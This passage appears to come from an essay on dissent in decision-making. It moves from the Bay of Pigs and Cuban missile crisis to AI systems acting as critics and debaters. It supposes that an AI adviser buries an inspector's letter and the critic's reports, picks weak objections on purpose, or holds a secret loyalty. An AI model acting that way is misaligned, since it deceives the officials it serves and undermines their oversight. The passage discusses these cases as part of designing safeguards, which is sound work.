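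In 1998, Roderick Kramer used records that Janis hadn't seen to argue that Kennedy's political worries explain the Bay of Pigs better than groupthink does. Kennedy had attacked the previous administration as weak on Cuba, so cancelling the invasion would have embarrassed him. A devil's advocate could have told him that the landing would probably fail, but not how to cancel it without embarrassment.

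Kennedy secretly recorded many of the ExComm meetings. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, concluded from the tapes that the president often resisted his advisers' pressure for military action. On 27 October most of them opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. Kennedy decided on the trade with a smaller group of advisers and kept it from the rest. The formal debate may have given him time and better arguments, but he reached part of the settlement outside it. Debate among the advisers also could not have revealed that Soviet troops in Cuba already had battlefield nuclear weapons, because none of them knew it.

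The most useful dissent may have come before ExComm met. In September 1962 the CIA's analysts judged in an official estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the agency's director, disagreed. He reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles arriving there must be protecting something valuable, and pressed for more spy flights. One of them found the nuclear missiles on 14 October. McCone believed what he was saying, could speak to the president, and could ask for new evidence.

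### Can an AI system be the critic?

An AI critic costs little and has no career to risk. It could also read far more than a small human unit, whose limited capacity to read everything is a growing problem according to the book on the Israeli department. In an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues (2024), groups made decisions with recommendations from one AI system while a language model played devil's advocate. The experiment found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendations more appropriately when the language model argued against them.

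Soohwan Lee and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of three senior members and one junior. Members, especially the juniors, were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when an AI system supplied counterarguments. An official who is afraid to contradict a minister might find it easier to agree with a chatbot that has already done so. But greater satisfaction doesn't mean the groups reached more accurate conclusions, since sycophantic chatbots are popular too.

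In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. A judge who can't check a whole argument may still be able to follow when one debater points out the weakest step in the other's. Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was genuine. A minister asking how a rival government will react has no such text to check the answers against.

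In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested harder questions by asking people with strong opinions to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than those who consulted only one. Sceptics of the mainstream view gained less than people who already held it. Here too, the researchers could look up whether the claims were true.

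A leader also shouldn't judge a debate by how sure the debaters sound. Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen (2025) asked models during policy debates how likely they were to win. The average answer rose from about 73% at the start to 83% by the last round, although only one side could win.

### When the second model repeats the first one's errors

Different models make correlated errors, so an AI critic can miss the same mistakes as the adviser. In an invented example, an AI adviser makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. An independent critic objects to 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 good ones. A second critic is just as able but shares the adviser's blind spots on 5 of the 10 errors, so it catches only 3.

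| Critic | Objections | Objections that are justified | Unopposed advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 10% |
| Always objects | 100 | 10% | – |
| Independent | 15 | 40% | 4.7% |
| Shares half the blind spots | 12 | 25% | 8.0% |

The critic that always objects doesn't help the minister tell which recommendations are wrong, so she has to weigh every argument herself. The last critic is the most misleading. If she believes it is independent, she will think its silence has more than halved the risk of error, when the risk has fallen only from 10% to 8%.

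Letting an AI adviser and an AI critic talk until they agree can make the advice worse. Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield (2025) found that models in a discussion sometimes switched from a correct answer to another model's wrong one. A minister should therefore collect the critic's answer before the critic sees the adviser's, and ask to see any disagreement that remains.

What the critic reads may matter as much as who built it. In the bridge example, a rival company's model that saw only the two-page summary couldn't discover how serious the cracks were. A copy of the original model might discover this if someone gave it all three inspection reports and told it to look for omissions. But the copy would have any secret loyalty the original had, so the minister would still need another vendor's model to check for that.

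### What a critic needs

A critic must be able to reach the leader without going through the adviser. If the transport minister's AI system also files the critic's reports, it can bury them as it buried the inspector's letter. The critic also needs its own evidence, which McCone got from the spy flights and the Israeli unit lacked. A human critic needs protection from dismissal, and an AI critic needs similar protection because an official who finds it annoying could soften its instructions in a minute. Somebody outside the minister's office should therefore control those instructions.

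The Israeli unit had good access, but there is no sign that anyone had to answer its notes. A duty to respond would oblige the adviser or the minister to write down why an objection was wrong or what evidence would settle it. This takes time, so it would suit a decision to go to war better than a routine purchase. The written answers would also give investigators a record to compare with what happened later.

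A leader can satisfy all these conditions and still treat dissent as a formality. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, but President Lyndon Johnson's officials came to treat him as the house devil's advocate. James Thomson, who had worked in the administration, wrote in 1968 that the arrangement pleased everyone, because Ball felt he had spoken up and the others felt they had given the case against the war a fair hearing. Meanwhile, the war continued to grow. The label made Ball's sincere dissent sound assigned, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that this would have made his arguments easier to dismiss.

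AI makes it easier for leaders to invite criticism without taking it seriously. A minister can ask a chatbot for five objections, read them in a minute and tell parliament that she has tested her plan. She may end up more confident than if nobody had objected. Her AI adviser could even offer to supply the objections and choose weak ones. Writing down beforehand what would change her mind is a partial safeguard. Her staff could also count how often criticism has led her to alter a plan or ask for more evidence. If it never has in a hundred decisions, she is more likely to be ignoring criticism than to have had an excellent plan every time.
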